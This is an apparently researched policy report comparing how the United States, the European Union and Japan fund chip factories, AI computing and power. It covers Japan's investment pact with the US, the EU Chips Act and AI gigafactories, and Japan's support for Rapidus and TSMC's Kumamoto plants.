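The largest sum that the US government can direct towards power and chips comes from Japan. In a 2025 trade agreement, Japan promised $550 billion of investment and loans for projects in the United States, and the United States lowered its tariffs on Japanese goods. Japanese state-backed lenders provide the money, and the US president chooses the projects.

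Nearly all of the money so far has gone to energy. *Япония вложит $550 млрд в США в обмен на более низкие пошлины*, in which the Ukrainian news agency UNN summarizes a Bloomberg report, puts the first round at $36 billion for oil, gas and raw materials and the second at $73 billion for nuclear and gas-fired power. *Japan says progress made on $550B pact* (Stan, 2026) reports that Japan's trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, said in September 2026 that AI and chips would feature heavily in the third round.

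The chip project in that round is a pair of new GlobalFoundries plants in New York, costing up to $21 billion. Japan will provide investment, loans and guarantees for the first, which will cost about $10 billion, and construction is due to begin this year, according to Tuoi Tre News' *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge* (2026). GlobalFoundries doesn't make leading-edge processors. Akazawa linked the project to AI data centres, which use the kinds of chips the company makes, as do cars and phones. The company's CHIPS Act award also covers a new factory in New York. If that factory is one of the two plants, adding the sums would count it twice.

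The president can pick among very different projects without asking Congress for money, so these choices may be better evidence of Washington's beliefs than its own budget. With $73 billion for power against about $10 billion for chips, they suggest that the administration worries much more about electricity than its chip programme shows. But power plants also serve households and factories, and the first round went largely to oil and gas, which the administration would have wanted without any AI boom. Japan has its own interests too, since it needs the loans repaid and its companies hope for orders. Tokyo Electron is expected to sell equipment to the GlobalFoundries plant, and Renesas, a Japanese chipmaker, plans to buy some of its output. Japan and the United States had selected projects for less than a quarter of the $550 billion by October 2026, so the mix could still change considerably.

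The table below lists the factory awards as of July 2026. It groups quantum computing and Extropic's chips with research and AI firms, and power chips, including those for fusion machines, with mature-chip fabs.

| Category | Factory awards, final | Research deals since late 2025 | Other federal or federally directed money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic fabs | $19.2 billion (61%); Intel's $7.9 billion fully paid | None | $5 billion loan for TSMC; most of the tax credit, probably |
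| Memory | $6.9 billion (22%) | $245 million in a letter | $500 million loan for SK hynix |
| Mature-chip fabs | $3.6 billion (12%) | $250 million final; $333 million in letters | About $10 billion from Japan for GlobalFoundries, announced |
| Tools, materials and design software | $1.4 billion (4%) | $650 million final; $56 million in a letter | $1.3 billion loan for USA Rare Earth |
| Packaging and optical links | $0.6 billion (2%) | $520 million in letters | Two $100 million packaging awards from January 2025, undecided |
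| Data centres and electricity | None | None | $73 billion from Japan for power plants, announced; $1 billion loan for Constellation; federal land |
| Models, AI firms, research and talent | $293 million for training, included in the awards above | $813 million final and $1.2 billion in letters for quantum computing; $75 million in a letter for Extropic | $5 billion for AI in science, announced |
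| Safety, evaluation and security | None | $34 million in a letter for OBSIDIA | $3.2 billion for Intel through Secure Enclave; the small budget of the federal AI testing centre |

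## What has the European Union paid for?

The EU announced €43 billion for chips, close to what Congress gave the American programme. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, controls only about a tenth of it. National governments decide on most of the rest, and a small part is private money that officials hope to attract. The EU later announced a €30 billion plan for AI data centres, but it has so far set aside only about €1 billion of its own money for it.

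### Who pays

The EU's budget is only about 1 percent of its members' combined income, too little to fund many chip factories. National governments have more money, but they usually need the Commission's permission to subsidise a company, because rich countries could otherwise outbid poor ones. Under the 2023 Chips Act, the Commission can approve large subsidies for a "first-of-a-kind" factory, meaning one that brings a process or product the EU doesn't yet have. A factory for older chips can qualify if it uses less energy or a new material. The Commission can reject a subsidy that a government proposes, but it has no mandate to coordinate national plans, according to *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), a report by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's spending watchdog.

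Governments can also fund research and early production through joint projects that span several countries. The Commission approved €1.9 billion of aid for such projects by 32 chip companies in 2018, and €8.1 billion for 56 companies in 14 countries in 2023. Approval is slow. An evaluation for the German government mentioned a wait of four years.

The auditors show where officials expected the €43 billion to come from:

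| Source | € billion |
|---|---|
| National aid for first-of-a-kind factories | 21.9 |
| National aid for the joint projects approved in 2023 | 8.1 |
| Other national money | 5.3 |
| EU budget, managed by the Commission and its chip research partnership | 4.5 |
| Other EU money, including some from the next budget | 1.4 |
| Private equity that officials hope to attract | 2.1 |
| Total | 43.3 |

The Commission expected companies to add about as much again, for a total of at least €86 billion. The largest item in the table, the €21.9 billion for factories, was an estimate of what governments would give, not a budget, and companies had not yet agreed to build most of the factories.

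The total also leaves out tax breaks, which can be larger than EU grants. Between 2018 and 2022 the Netherlands gave two chip companies €3.1 billion in tax reductions, or about €620 million a year. EU funding for the whole Dutch chip industry averaged €66 million a year.

### The factories

By February 20, 2025, the Commission had approved aid for six first-of-a-kind factories. Aid for the first four totals the €10.2 billion that the auditors report.

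| Factory | Country | Approved | Aid (€ billion) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STMicroelectronics, Catania | Italy | 2022 | 0.3 | Silicon-carbide wafers |
| STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries, Crolles | France | 2023 | 2.9 | Low-power chips, 18 nanometres and above |
| STMicroelectronics, Catania | Italy | 2024 | 2.0 | Silicon-carbide power chips |
| ESMC, Dresden | Germany | 2024 | 5.0 | Chips for cars and industry, 12 to 28 nanometres |
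| Silicon Box, Novara | Italy | 2024 | 1.3 | Packaging |
| Infineon, Dresden | Germany | 2025 | 0.9 | Power chips and similar |

ESMC is the company TSMC set up to build its first European factory. TSMC owns 70 percent, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP, which all sell chips to carmakers, own 10 percent each. Factories for mature chips account for 87 percent of the €12.4 billion in the table, packaging for 10 percent and materials for 2 percent. None of the six factories will make leading-edge processors. In December 2025 the Commission approved another €623 million for two German factories that also make mature chips, one run by GlobalFoundries and the other by X-Fab.

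Leading-edge logic would have had about 44 percent of the approved money instead of none if Intel had gone ahead with two factories in Magdeburg. In 2023 the German government promised the company €9.9 billion towards the project, which was worth more than €30 billion. Intel postponed it in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, the same month it cast doubt on its Ohio plant. The Commission had not yet approved the aid, and Germany paid none of it. The auditors had warned that a single cancellation could have such a large effect, because so much of the money goes to a few large projects. The table therefore has no leading-edge factories more because of Intel's troubles than because of any European judgement about what AI needs.

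The aid for the first four factories covers about a third of their cost, while American awards for large projects cover 5 to 13 percent. The American percentages understate total support, because the United States also gives chipmakers a 35 percent tax credit. The EU can't offer one because national governments control taxes.

Some of the aid probably displaces private money. Companies can start building before the Commission has ruled on their subsidy, which saves time but, as the auditors point out, favours companies that were ready to go ahead without it. For 2014–2020, the 14 large recipients the auditors examined invested €6.1 billion of their own alongside €2.3 billion of public money, or about €2.65 for every public euro. For 2021–2027 they plan to invest €14.1 billion alongside €9.2 billion, or about €1.50 for every public euro. More displacement would explain the fall, but so would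 a shift to less profitable factories that needed more help.

There is no reliable figure for how much of this aid governments have paid. Approval only permits a government to pay, and neither governments nor companies have to tell the Commission how an approved factory is progressing. When the auditors visited, officials were tracking planned factories partly through press releases.

### The money Brussels controls

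The Commission's own priorities are clearer in the research part of the Chips Act, for which it planned about €3.1 billion of EU money. Pilot lines, where companies and researchers try out new processes, get €1.86 billion (59 percent), which national governments are supposed to match. A fund for start-ups gets €550 million, an online design platform €400 million, quantum chips €200 million, and a network of advice centres €136 million.

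The five pilot lines are for logic chips beyond 2 nanometres (at imec, a research institute in Belgium), packaging, optical chips, low-power chips and power chips. The mix suggests that officials think Europe is good at chip research but bad at turning it into products. This evidence is weaker because research institutes helped to design the programme. The auditors found that the first four calls largely formalised what the Commission, the institutes and leading companies had already discussed, and that few others were able to bid.

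Better research may not bring factories either. The auditors examined two earlier EU projects on cutting-edge manufacturing and found that the equipment from those projects was mostly used outside the EU. ASML follows the same pattern on a much larger scale, as most of the leading-edge factories that use its machines are outside the EU.

### The 20 percent target

In 2021 the Commission set a target for the EU to make 20 percent, by value, of the world's "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips by 2030. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2025 that the Chips Act was very unlikely to achieve this target. It relied partly on the Commission's July 2024 forecast that the EU's share would rise from 9.8 percent in 2022 to 11.7 percent in 2030 (EUbusiness gives both figures). The EU would have to roughly quadruple its capacity to reach 20 percent. ASML estimated in 2022 that this would take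 about €251 billion of investment, and that just keeping an 8 percent share would take €63 billion.

The starting point was wrong too. The Commission said it wanted to double a 10 percent share, but that figure measured European companies' revenue across the whole chip industry. In 2020 the EU couldn't make any chips below 22 nanometres, so its share of cutting-edge production was zero.

In its reply, the European Commission (2025) said that the act had "catalysed" more than €80 billion of investment in factories and might have raised the EU's share of the market. It said its own part in the funding was small because factory aid comes from national budgets, which vary. The auditors had asked for an urgent "reality check" on the target in 2025, but the Commission agreed only to include one in a review due in September 2026.

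*Chips Act 2.0* (2026), an account of the Commission's new proposal by the industry association AENEAS, credits the first act with a little over €52 billion of public and private money, well below the earlier claim of €80 billion. The difference is close to the cost of Intel's Magdeburg project, which may explain it, but the two figures may also count different things.

The forecast of 11.7 percent now looks optimistic as well. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), world chip sales will rise from $796 billion in 2025 to about $1.51 trillion in 2026, mainly because of AI processors and HBM. Europe makes almost none of either. European companies would have to nearly double their sales in one year just to keep their share.

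### The next Chips Act

The Commission proposed a replacement, usually called Chips Act 2.0, on June 3, 2026. It is not yet law. The proposal is with Parliament's industry committee, and national governments must also agree. The European Parliamentary Research Service says the first act focused too much on very large factories and too little on advanced design, packaging, materials and demand from industry. The new act would keep the old one's structure but let governments subsidise first-of-a-kind factories for chipmaking equipment and specialty materials, according to Bits&Chips' *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority* (2026). It would also cover optical chips and encourage public bodies to buy innovative European ones.

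The same institution changed its priorities after its flagship project failed, which is fairly good evidence of what officials have learned. They seem to have concluded that Europe lacks customers for advanced chips as well as factories. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) lists weak demand from European industry among the causes. The two problems it addresses are dependence on other countries and poor preparation for a crisis, not a shortage of computing power for AI.

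But the proposal has no money attached yet. Science Business reported in June that the Commission had not indicated the budget, because governments are still negotiating the EU's spending for 2028–34. In November the chip industry's trade association asked for funding reserved for its sector (ESIA's *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026)).

### AI factories and gigafactories

The EU pays for AI computing through EuroHPC, a partnership with national governments that buys public supercomputers. EuroHPC has selected 19 "AI factories" in 16 countries, which are centres built around these machines to help start-ups and researchers use them. It puts the investment at €2.6 billion. Several of these supercomputers already run, so EuroHPC and its members must have paid part of that sum. One of the machines, JUPITER in Germany, was among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November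 2026, according to EuroHPC's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that the EU would mobilise €20 billion for much larger sites called AI gigafactories. The money was part of InvestAI, the plan with the €200 billion target. Her announcement came three weeks after OpenAI and its partners unveiled Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project in the United States. The timing is consistent with the EU imitating Stargate, although many Europeans had already been asking for more computing power.

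Bidding opened on July 30, 2026, for up to seven AI gigafactories. By then the total was €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and national governments and €20 billion from private investors. *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), from the digital policy think tank Open Future, lists four sites with at least 75,000 accelerators each and three with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that the sites would more than double the EU's AI computing power and would use American chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together spent more than ten times the €30 billion (around $34 billion) in 2025 alone.

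The EU and national governments will promise to buy computing time from the sites once they are running, rather than pay to build them. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU's purchases can't exceed 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the governments taking part must at least match them. If the equipment at one site cost €4 billion, the EU could buy up to €680 million of computing time. If governments bought the same amount, public purchases would equal about a third of the equipment's cost, but they would come years after the private owners had paid for all of it.

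Only €1 billion of EU money comes from the current budget, and another €4 billion depends on the next one. National governments are also slow to commit. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 signed up to buy computing time jointly. But France, one of the richest, plans to contribute €100 million (Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*). If all 18 gave that much, they would match the first €1 billion but cover little more than a third of the €5 billion the full plan needs from them.

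EuroHPC had not selected any gigafactory by early December 2026, so it had not paid for any computing time from one. Bids were originally due on November 12. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for one of the two lots to February 4, 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures, and the deadline for the other to December 3. According to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have sites running within 18 months. On that schedule, the public would buy its first computing time in 2028.

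European AI models get far less. In April 2026 EuroHPC JU (2026) offered up to €12.5 million over three years to improve coordination and data around the AI factories. OpenEuroLLM, a project by universities and companies to build open language models for European languages, began in 2025 with €37.4 million, about €20 million of it from the EU. Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, has raised much more from private investors. ASML invested €1.3 billion in it in September 2025, and Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, holds a smaller stake. Abu Dhabi's MGX is also investing in Europe, as a partner in a planned data-centre campus near Paris.

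### What was Europe trying to fix?

The gigafactories are the main evidence that EU officials think computing power is Europe's AI bottleneck. According to Open Future, the EU regulation let officials either help pay for the equipment or promise to buy computing time, and they chose the promise. Such a promise most helps investors who have capital but aren't sure they will find customers, so the choice suggests that officials thought uncertain demand was holding private investors back. But promising to buy also postpones most of the spending until the next budget, and a Commission with only €1 billion to offer might have chosen it for that reason alone.

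The factory money fits a different worry, the supply of mature chips. During the pandemic, chip shortages cut German car production to its 1975 level, and the chips carmakers lacked were mostly mature ones. The auditors cite a survey in which European companies expected most of their demand up to 2024 to be for chips of 65 to 90 nanometres, and they note that more than 30 percent of the EU's imports of mainstream chips come from China. Dresden's car-chip factory, which European chipmakers partly own, is a sensible response to that worry but has little to do with AI. The Commission's public target was still for cutting-edge chips, and the large subsidy that would have served that target was the one for Intel.

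The mix of factories, though, is best explained by which governments could pay and which companies approached them. Germany provides 48 percent of the €12.4 billion, Italy 29 percent and France 23 percent. The other 24 member states provide nothing. Most of the money goes to places that already had chip companies, such as Dresden, Catania and the Grenoble area. This spending therefore reveals very little about what the EU as a whole believes AI needs.

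Some critics think Europe is limited by demand for computing rather than by a lack of buildings. Open Future notes that the gigafactories' main early customers may be foreign cloud companies, whose services may not have to meet the sites' rules on European control. Public money intended to reduce Europe's dependence on Amazon, Microsoft and Google could then help to build data centres for them. Open Future also questions whether European companies and researchers will need computing on this scale. The European Commission hopes that large, predictable orders will eventually encourage Europeans to design and make their own AI processors. That would be a reason to build ahead of demand, but the call does not guarantee that they will do so.

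The doubt about demand seems justified for the large sites. Private investors are supposed to provide two thirds of the money, and if European customers were waiting for computing power on this scale, cloud companies, which already build data centres in Europe, would probably be supplying it without a public guarantee. But researchers and small start-ups can need computing power that they can't afford at the market price, and the AI factories serve them better than a gigafactory that has to earn a return.

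Energy prices are another possible bottleneck. The auditors list high electricity prices among the risks to the Chips Act and say that newer manufacturing processes can need up to ten times as much power as older ones. Data centres face the same prices. Yet the EU's chip and computing programmes don't pay for power plants or grid connections, and bidders for the gigafactories must show that they have enough power themselves. EU subsidy rules can also stop governments from lowering these costs. Germany exempted large electricity users, including chipmakers, from network charges, but the Commission ruled the exemption illegal and made Germany recover the money. A member state that thought electricity was its bottleneck would therefore have trouble showing it through subsidies.

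A lack of private capital probably matters as well, especially for factories. ASML's estimate of €251 billion is almost three times the €86 billion the Commission hoped to raise from all sources. Intel's withdrawal suggests that more public money wouldn't have been enough. Germany offered to cover almost a third of the cost, but Intel still left because it didn't expect enough customers.

The factory aid in the table is the amount the Commission has approved, and it is unclear how much governments have paid. The amounts in the middle column are planned EU contributions. The table leaves out the €8.1 billion for joint projects, which covers several categories.

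| Category | National aid | EU budget | Computing and other money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic fabs | None; €9.9 billion promised to Intel, cancelled | Pilot line at imec, part of €1.86 billion for five lines | None |
| Memory | None for factories | None specifically | None |
| Mature-chip fabs | €10.8 billion approved by February 2025; €0.6 billion more that December | Pilot lines for low-power and power chips | None |
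| Tools, materials and design software | €0.3 billion approved for silicon-carbide wafers | €400 million for the design platform | Dutch tax reductions of €3.1 billion for two chip companies, 2018–22 |
| Packaging and optical links | €1.3 billion approved for Silicon Box | Pilot lines for packaging and optical chips | None |
| Data centres and electricity | At least €1 billion expected for gigafactories, to match the EU | €1 billion set aside for gigafactories; €4 billion more depends on the next budget | €2.6 billion for AI factories, EU and national, partly paid |
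| Models, AI firms, research and talent | Bpifrance's stake in Mistral | €550 million for start-ups; €200 million for quantum chips; €136 million for advice centres | €12.5 million offered around the AI factories; about €20 million for OpenEuroLLM |
| Safety, evaluation and security | None in these programmes | None in these programmes; the EU AI Office, which supervises large AI models, has separate funding | None |

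## What has Japan paid for?

When Intel gave up its German factories, the EU had no leading-edge project left to fund. Japan had no leading-edge chipmaker either, and it has spent heavily to create one. Since 2021 the government has budgeted about ¥6.5 trillion (roughly $41 billion) for chips and AI. About 40 percent of that is for Rapidus, a company that eight Japanese firms founded in 2022. Rapidus doesn't expect to mass-produce chips until the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028).

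### The ¥10 trillion framework

Japan's cabinet approved the current plan on November 22, 2024. *AI and Semiconductor Industry Strengthening Framework*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, puts public support at more than ¥10 trillion by fiscal 2030. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) runs the framework and hopes it will lead to more than ¥50 trillion of public and private investment over ten years.

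According to METI's *経済産業省における半導体政策の動向について* (2026), about ¥6 trillion of the support is for grants and research contracts, and at least ¥4 trillion is for equity and loan guarantees. The equity and guarantees could cost the state far less than their face value.

The government pays for the framework partly with money it recovers from older public funds and with transfers from the account that holds its investments, as METI explains. It also sells "green transition" bonds, which it plans to repay from future carbon charges. These bonds cover ¥775 billion, or 24 percent, of the framework's budgets so far. METI's *第８回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026), slides for an expert committee that met in April, lists those budgets:

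| Budget | ¥ billion | Largest items |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, supplementary | 1,463 | 992 for chip and AI research, 471 for chip factories |
| Fiscal 2025, initial | 333 | 162 for chip and AI research, 100 for Rapidus shares |
| Fiscal 2025, supplementary | 253 | 154 for chip and AI research, 99 for shared design and manufacturing facilities |
| Fiscal 2026, initial | 1,239 | 674 for chip and AI research, 387 for robot AI models, 150 for Rapidus shares |
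| Total | 3,287 | |

Japan has therefore budgeted about a third of the ¥10 trillion in the first three of the seven fiscal years. It had already budgeted about ¥3.2 trillion for chips in fiscal 2021 to 2023, which brings the total to ¥6.5 trillion. Some of this money is not yet under contract.

A much larger figure, ¥101.6 trillion for AI and chips, has circulated since June 2026. It comes from a government roadmap reported in *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion* (Yu, 2026) and includes private investment, which would have to supply most of it unless the state spent many times what it has budgeted so far.

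### Rapidus

Rapidus wants to make 2-nanometre chips in Chitose, Hokkaido, with technical help from IBM. TSMC began mass-producing that generation at the end of 2025. Rapidus has made 2-nanometre prototypes, according to *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略 2026年版* (2026), a strategy paper by the chip division of JEITA, Japan's electronics industry association. Its next steps are to release a full process design kit (the rules and standard parts customers need to design chips for its factory) and to begin mass production. It then has to generate more cash than it spends, and it hopes to list on the stock market around fiscal 2031.

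The state supports Rapidus by buying shares and through research contracts, which pay for development work the government commissions. The amounts below are in billions of yen. The contract figures come from METI, and the figures for share purchases after 2026 come from 권 (2026), *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토*, a Korean report based on Japanese newspapers.

| Fiscal year | Research contracts | Share purchases | Status |
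|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2025 | About 1,700 | 100 | Contract money budgeted; shares paid for by February 2026 |
| 2026 | About 630 | 150 | Contract money budgeted; shares paid for in June 2026 |
| 2027 | About 300 | 150 | Planned; METI has requested the share money |
| 2028 | Undecided | 150 | Under consideration |
| 2029 | Undecided | 100 | Under consideration |

The first two rows add up to ¥2.58 trillion, which matches the ¥2.6 trillion in state support so far that the broadcaster NHK reported in June, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). But fiscal 2026 runs until March 2027, so Rapidus can't yet have spent all of this money. The planned money would bring the total to about ¥3.3 trillion.

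The contract money comes from a research programme that METI set up for "post-5G" telecoms. The programme's official target is for at least half of the technologies it develops to reach practical use. Officials could meet that target even if Rapidus never runs a profitable factory.

Private investors have put in much less. By February 2026, 32 companies had invested ¥167.6 billion, more than the expected ¥130 billion. Rapidus still wants around ¥1 trillion of private equity in total and more than ¥2 trillion of private loans, with the help of state guarantees. Banks will lend on that scale only if the company has enough capital, which is why METI plans to buy more shares. Newsweek Japan's *経産省、ラピダスに財投からの追加出資と税制優遇措置を要求 量産開始視野に* reports that the ministry has also asked for tax breaks.

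Japan's funding for Rapidus probably displaced almost no private investment, because nobody else was offering trillions of yen for a new leading-edge chipmaker. It is therefore better evidence of what the government wants than a subsidy for a factory that TSMC might have built anyway. The lack of private funding on that scale also suggests that investors doubt Rapidus will be profitable.

### Shares without votes

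The government's ¥250 billion is 59 percent of the ¥424.95 billion in Rapidus funding reported in Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026). But the government's first ¥100 billion bought only 11.5 percent of the votes, and Rapidus's finance chief said private shareholders would keep more than 80 percent of the votes in normal times, even after the government's next purchase. Most of the government's shares carry no votes so that managers can make decisions quickly.

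In an emergency, the government can convert those shares into voting shares, which would give it more than two thirds of the votes. METI's rules allow this if Rapidus is likely to become insolvent, if its main executives can't work for a long time, or if the company commits fraud, breaks the law or lies to the government. Talks to fix the problem must have failed first. The government also owns a "golden share", which lets it veto important decisions that threaten economic security or its chip policy.

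The golden share resembles the clause that discourages Intel from selling its factories. Such a veto would help a government that feared losing the factory to a foreign owner, but would be of little use to one that only wanted more chips.

Under METI's funding plan, the state also contributes assets to Rapidus in return for shares. The assets are presumably the machines and buildings that the research contracts paid for, so adding the value of the shares to the ¥2.6 trillion would probably count the same spending twice.

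### Who will buy the chips?

凤凰网's *日本斥资1000亿，豪赌2nm* (2026), a Chinese site's version of a Reuters report, sets out the critics' case. Nori Chiou of the investment firm White Oak Capital says the biggest question is still who will use Rapidus's factory. In October 2026 Rapidus announced 17 partners, including Synopsys and India's Infosys, but they will help customers design chips rather than buy any. One executive whose company uses TSMC said it couldn't move everything to Rapidus because TSMC might not take it back if Rapidus failed. An analyst at a Japanese brokerage said even Samsung has struggled to run such a factory around the clock with a steady share of working chips.

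A government official told Reuters that nobody would know for ten years whether Rapidus had succeeded, and that no one could take responsibility. The official was recalling the Cool Japan Fund, a state-backed fund that lost money on its investments.

Rapidus's chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, says the world needs far more than one or two leading-edge manufacturers. When Rapidus announced its new investment in February, he said it was talking to more than 60 potential customers, mostly foreign and mostly in AI, high-performance computing and robotics. He expected some of them to make announcements late in 2026. Rapidus plans to process wafers one at a time instead of in batches, which should let it deliver small orders quickly. But Koike also compared the company's progress to reaching the first of ten stages in a mountain climb.

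METI answers the critics partly with evidence of demand. In its slides, it cites reports that TSMC had sold all its 2-nanometre capacity for 2026, and a bank's estimate that this generation will make up 70 to 90 percent of Nvidia's platform in 2028. Outside experts review the research programme every year before METI releases more money, and the ministry says its support after 2027 will depend on technical progress and how much private money Rapidus raises. But the minister, Ryosei Akazawa, has called Rapidus a national project that must succeed "without fail", which makes the threat to withhold money less believable.

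The same slides also show rivals expanding, which weakens the evidence of demand for Rapidus. TSMC reportedly plans three more 2-nanometre factories in Taiwan with a capacity of 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, and Samsung's Texas plant may grow from 20,000 to 50,000. Much of this capacity could arrive while Rapidus is still learning to run its own. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, sees room for Rapidus among customers whose orders are too small for TSMC to prioritise. These customers seem to be its most realistic market, and Koike's emphasis on speed suits them. Serving them could keep Rapidus in business, but it probably wouldn't replace much of Taiwan's output in a crisis.

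### Kumamoto

TSMC's plants in Kumamoto were a safer investment because TSMC already knew how to make the chips. METI approved a subsidy of up to ¥476 billion for the first plant in June 2022, and later one of up to ¥732 billion for the second. The original plans suited Japan's car and electronics companies. The first plant was to make 55,000 wafers a month at 12 to 28 nanometres, and the second 48,000 a month, mostly at 6 to 12 nanometres.

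TSMC has since changed both plans. According to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026), METI agreed on October 16, 2026 that the second factory could make 3-nanometre chips instead, because TSMC expects more demand from AI. The second factory will start in December 2028 with only 6,000 wafers a month. The first factory will drop its 12 to 16 nanometre processes and make 45,000 wafers a month at 22 to 28 nanometres.

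METI has put the subsidy for the new plan into its budget request for 2027, and TSMC intends to expand the plant if Japan pays more. If Japan paid the full ¥732 billion for the first phase alone, each wafer of monthly capacity would cost it ¥122 million, against ¥15 million under the old plan. A 3-nanometre wafer is worth far more than a 12-nanometre one, so the new plan isn't necessarily a bad deal. But Japanese carmakers have lost a planned domestic source of mid-range chips.

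The change also raised leading-edge logic's share of the ¥6.5 trillion. Before October, it was about 40 percent, all of it for Rapidus. With the second Kumamoto factory included, it is about 51 percent. TSMC chose the change and the ministry approved it, so the increase is better evidence of TSMC's forecasts than of Tokyo's beliefs.

Kumamoto has benefited, but unevenly. *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that production, investment and hiring have risen sharply, but that local companies have won only a limited share of the new spending. Officials often mention regional benefits in Kumamoto and Hokkaido, so regional policy is probably part of the motive.

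### Memory, materials and packaging

METI has approved seven factory plans, and the five outside Kumamoto are for memory. Japan's Kioxia makes flash memory in Yokkaichi and Kitakami, and America's Micron makes DRAM in Higashihiroshima. The first two memory subsidies, in 2022, were up to ¥92.9 billion for Kioxia and its American partner and up to ¥46.5 billion for Micron. By September 2025, the government had put about ¥2.17 trillion into the fund for all seven plans, according to METI's *半導体政策の動向* (2025). Subtracting the maximum subsidies for the two Kumamoto plans leaves about ¥960 billion, which is probably close to the most the five memory plans can receive.

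The support for Micron suggests that Japan cares more about where a memory plant is than about who owns it. AI accelerators also depend on DRAM, but Japan made the first award in September 2022, before AI companies were buying HBM in today's quantities.

Japan's strongest position is in materials and chipmaking machines, where the state has mostly bought companies rather than built factories. Japan Investment Corporation, a state-backed fund separate from the framework, led a buyout of JSR in 2024 for about ¥900 billion. JSR is a leading maker of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lets a machine print a pattern on a wafer. In 2025 the fund and two Japanese companies took over Shinko Electric, which makes the bases that chip packages sit on, for about ¥700 billion. Loans and the partners' money covered part of these prices, so the state spent less than these totals. Both companies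 were established and had willing private lenders, so the purchases show that the government wanted to control and reorganise these industries more than they show a shortage of capital.

The framework's research programme also pays for work on tools, materials and packaging in which Japan is ahead, but METI's budget lines don't separate this work from other chip research. *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC is expanding its own packaging and design work in Japan.

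### AI models and computing power

Until recently, AI itself got a small part of the money. METI's main programme for AI is GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, which subsidises computing power for companies developing models and connects them with owners of useful data. The first round aimed to build Japan's basic ability to develop large language models, and required participants to share what they learned. METI's *半導体・デジタル産業戦略の現状と今後* (2025) says that more than 300 people gained experience of model development in that round.

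Japan also supports companies that install AI computing equipment in the country. The state's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which holds the government's shares in Rapidus, can guarantee these companies' bonds and loans, according to an outline of the law by Japanese Law Translation, a government service. Guarantees barely appear in a budget unless a borrower defaults, so Japan's spending on computing understates its support.

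The fiscal 2026 budget marked a change, with ¥387.3 billion for "multimodal" models, which process images, sound and sensor data as well as text and could run robots. That is 31 percent of the year's framework money, against 63 percent for Rapidus. Green transition bonds pay for all of the model funding, which may have helped the project get funded when ordinary tax money was scarce. Noetra is one company developing such models with state support. Kimi Onoda, the AI minister, has said the government will invest more than ¥1 trillion in AI "in the near future", according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency.

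METI reasons that AI competition is moving from the size of models to how well companies use them in factories, hospitals and warehouses. Japan has detailed factory data and long experience with motors, sensors and control systems, neither of which American labs can collect from the web. The argument is plausible, but it also suits a government whose companies have fallen behind in general-purpose models. *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて* (秋元, 2025), an official's talk, opens with slides attributing Japan's weak growth partly to low investment at home, so some of this money would make sense to METI even if AI progress stalled.

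### The request for 2027

On August 31, 2026, METI requested ¥7.8 trillion for fiscal 2027, including ¥2 trillion for AI, chips and robots, according to The Star's *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026). The finance ministry can still cut the request. Jiji Press's *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* explains that the request includes spending METI would usually have sought in a supplementary budget later in the year. The ¥2 trillion should therefore be compared with the fiscal 2026 budget and the supplementary one before it, which together gave the framework ¥1.49 trillion. The new figure is about a third higher, and part of the increase could come from robot projects that the older figure left out.

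### What does Japan think it lacks?

Unlike most governments, Japan has published a list of its bottlenecks. The bottlenecks in METI's April slides are weak demand from Japanese industries that buy chips, declining competitiveness at the leading edge, other countries' subsidies together with US-China tensions, and a shortage of staff. METI calls the lack of chip designers urgent. Japan's spending doesn't closely match the list. Shared facilities for chip design and manufacturing have received ¥131 billion, or 4 percent of the framework's budgets, while Rapidus will receive ¥780 billion in fiscal 2026 alone. Training designers is much cheaper than equipping a factory, so 4 percent could be a serious effort. But a new factory can't do much about weak domestic demand, and if METI's list is right, Rapidus will have to find most of its customers abroad.

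Many in the Japanese industry see leading-edge manufacturing as what the country lacks. JEITA's *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略 2025年版* (2025) calls it the "missing link" and says that most of the money so far has gone to it. The phrase fits Rapidus, since Japan already makes machines and materials for other countries' leading-edge factories. JEITA also asks for more support for fields in which Japan has stayed competitive. Its members work in those fields, so this is partly lobbying, but it also suggests that protecting existing strengths had not been the government's main aim.

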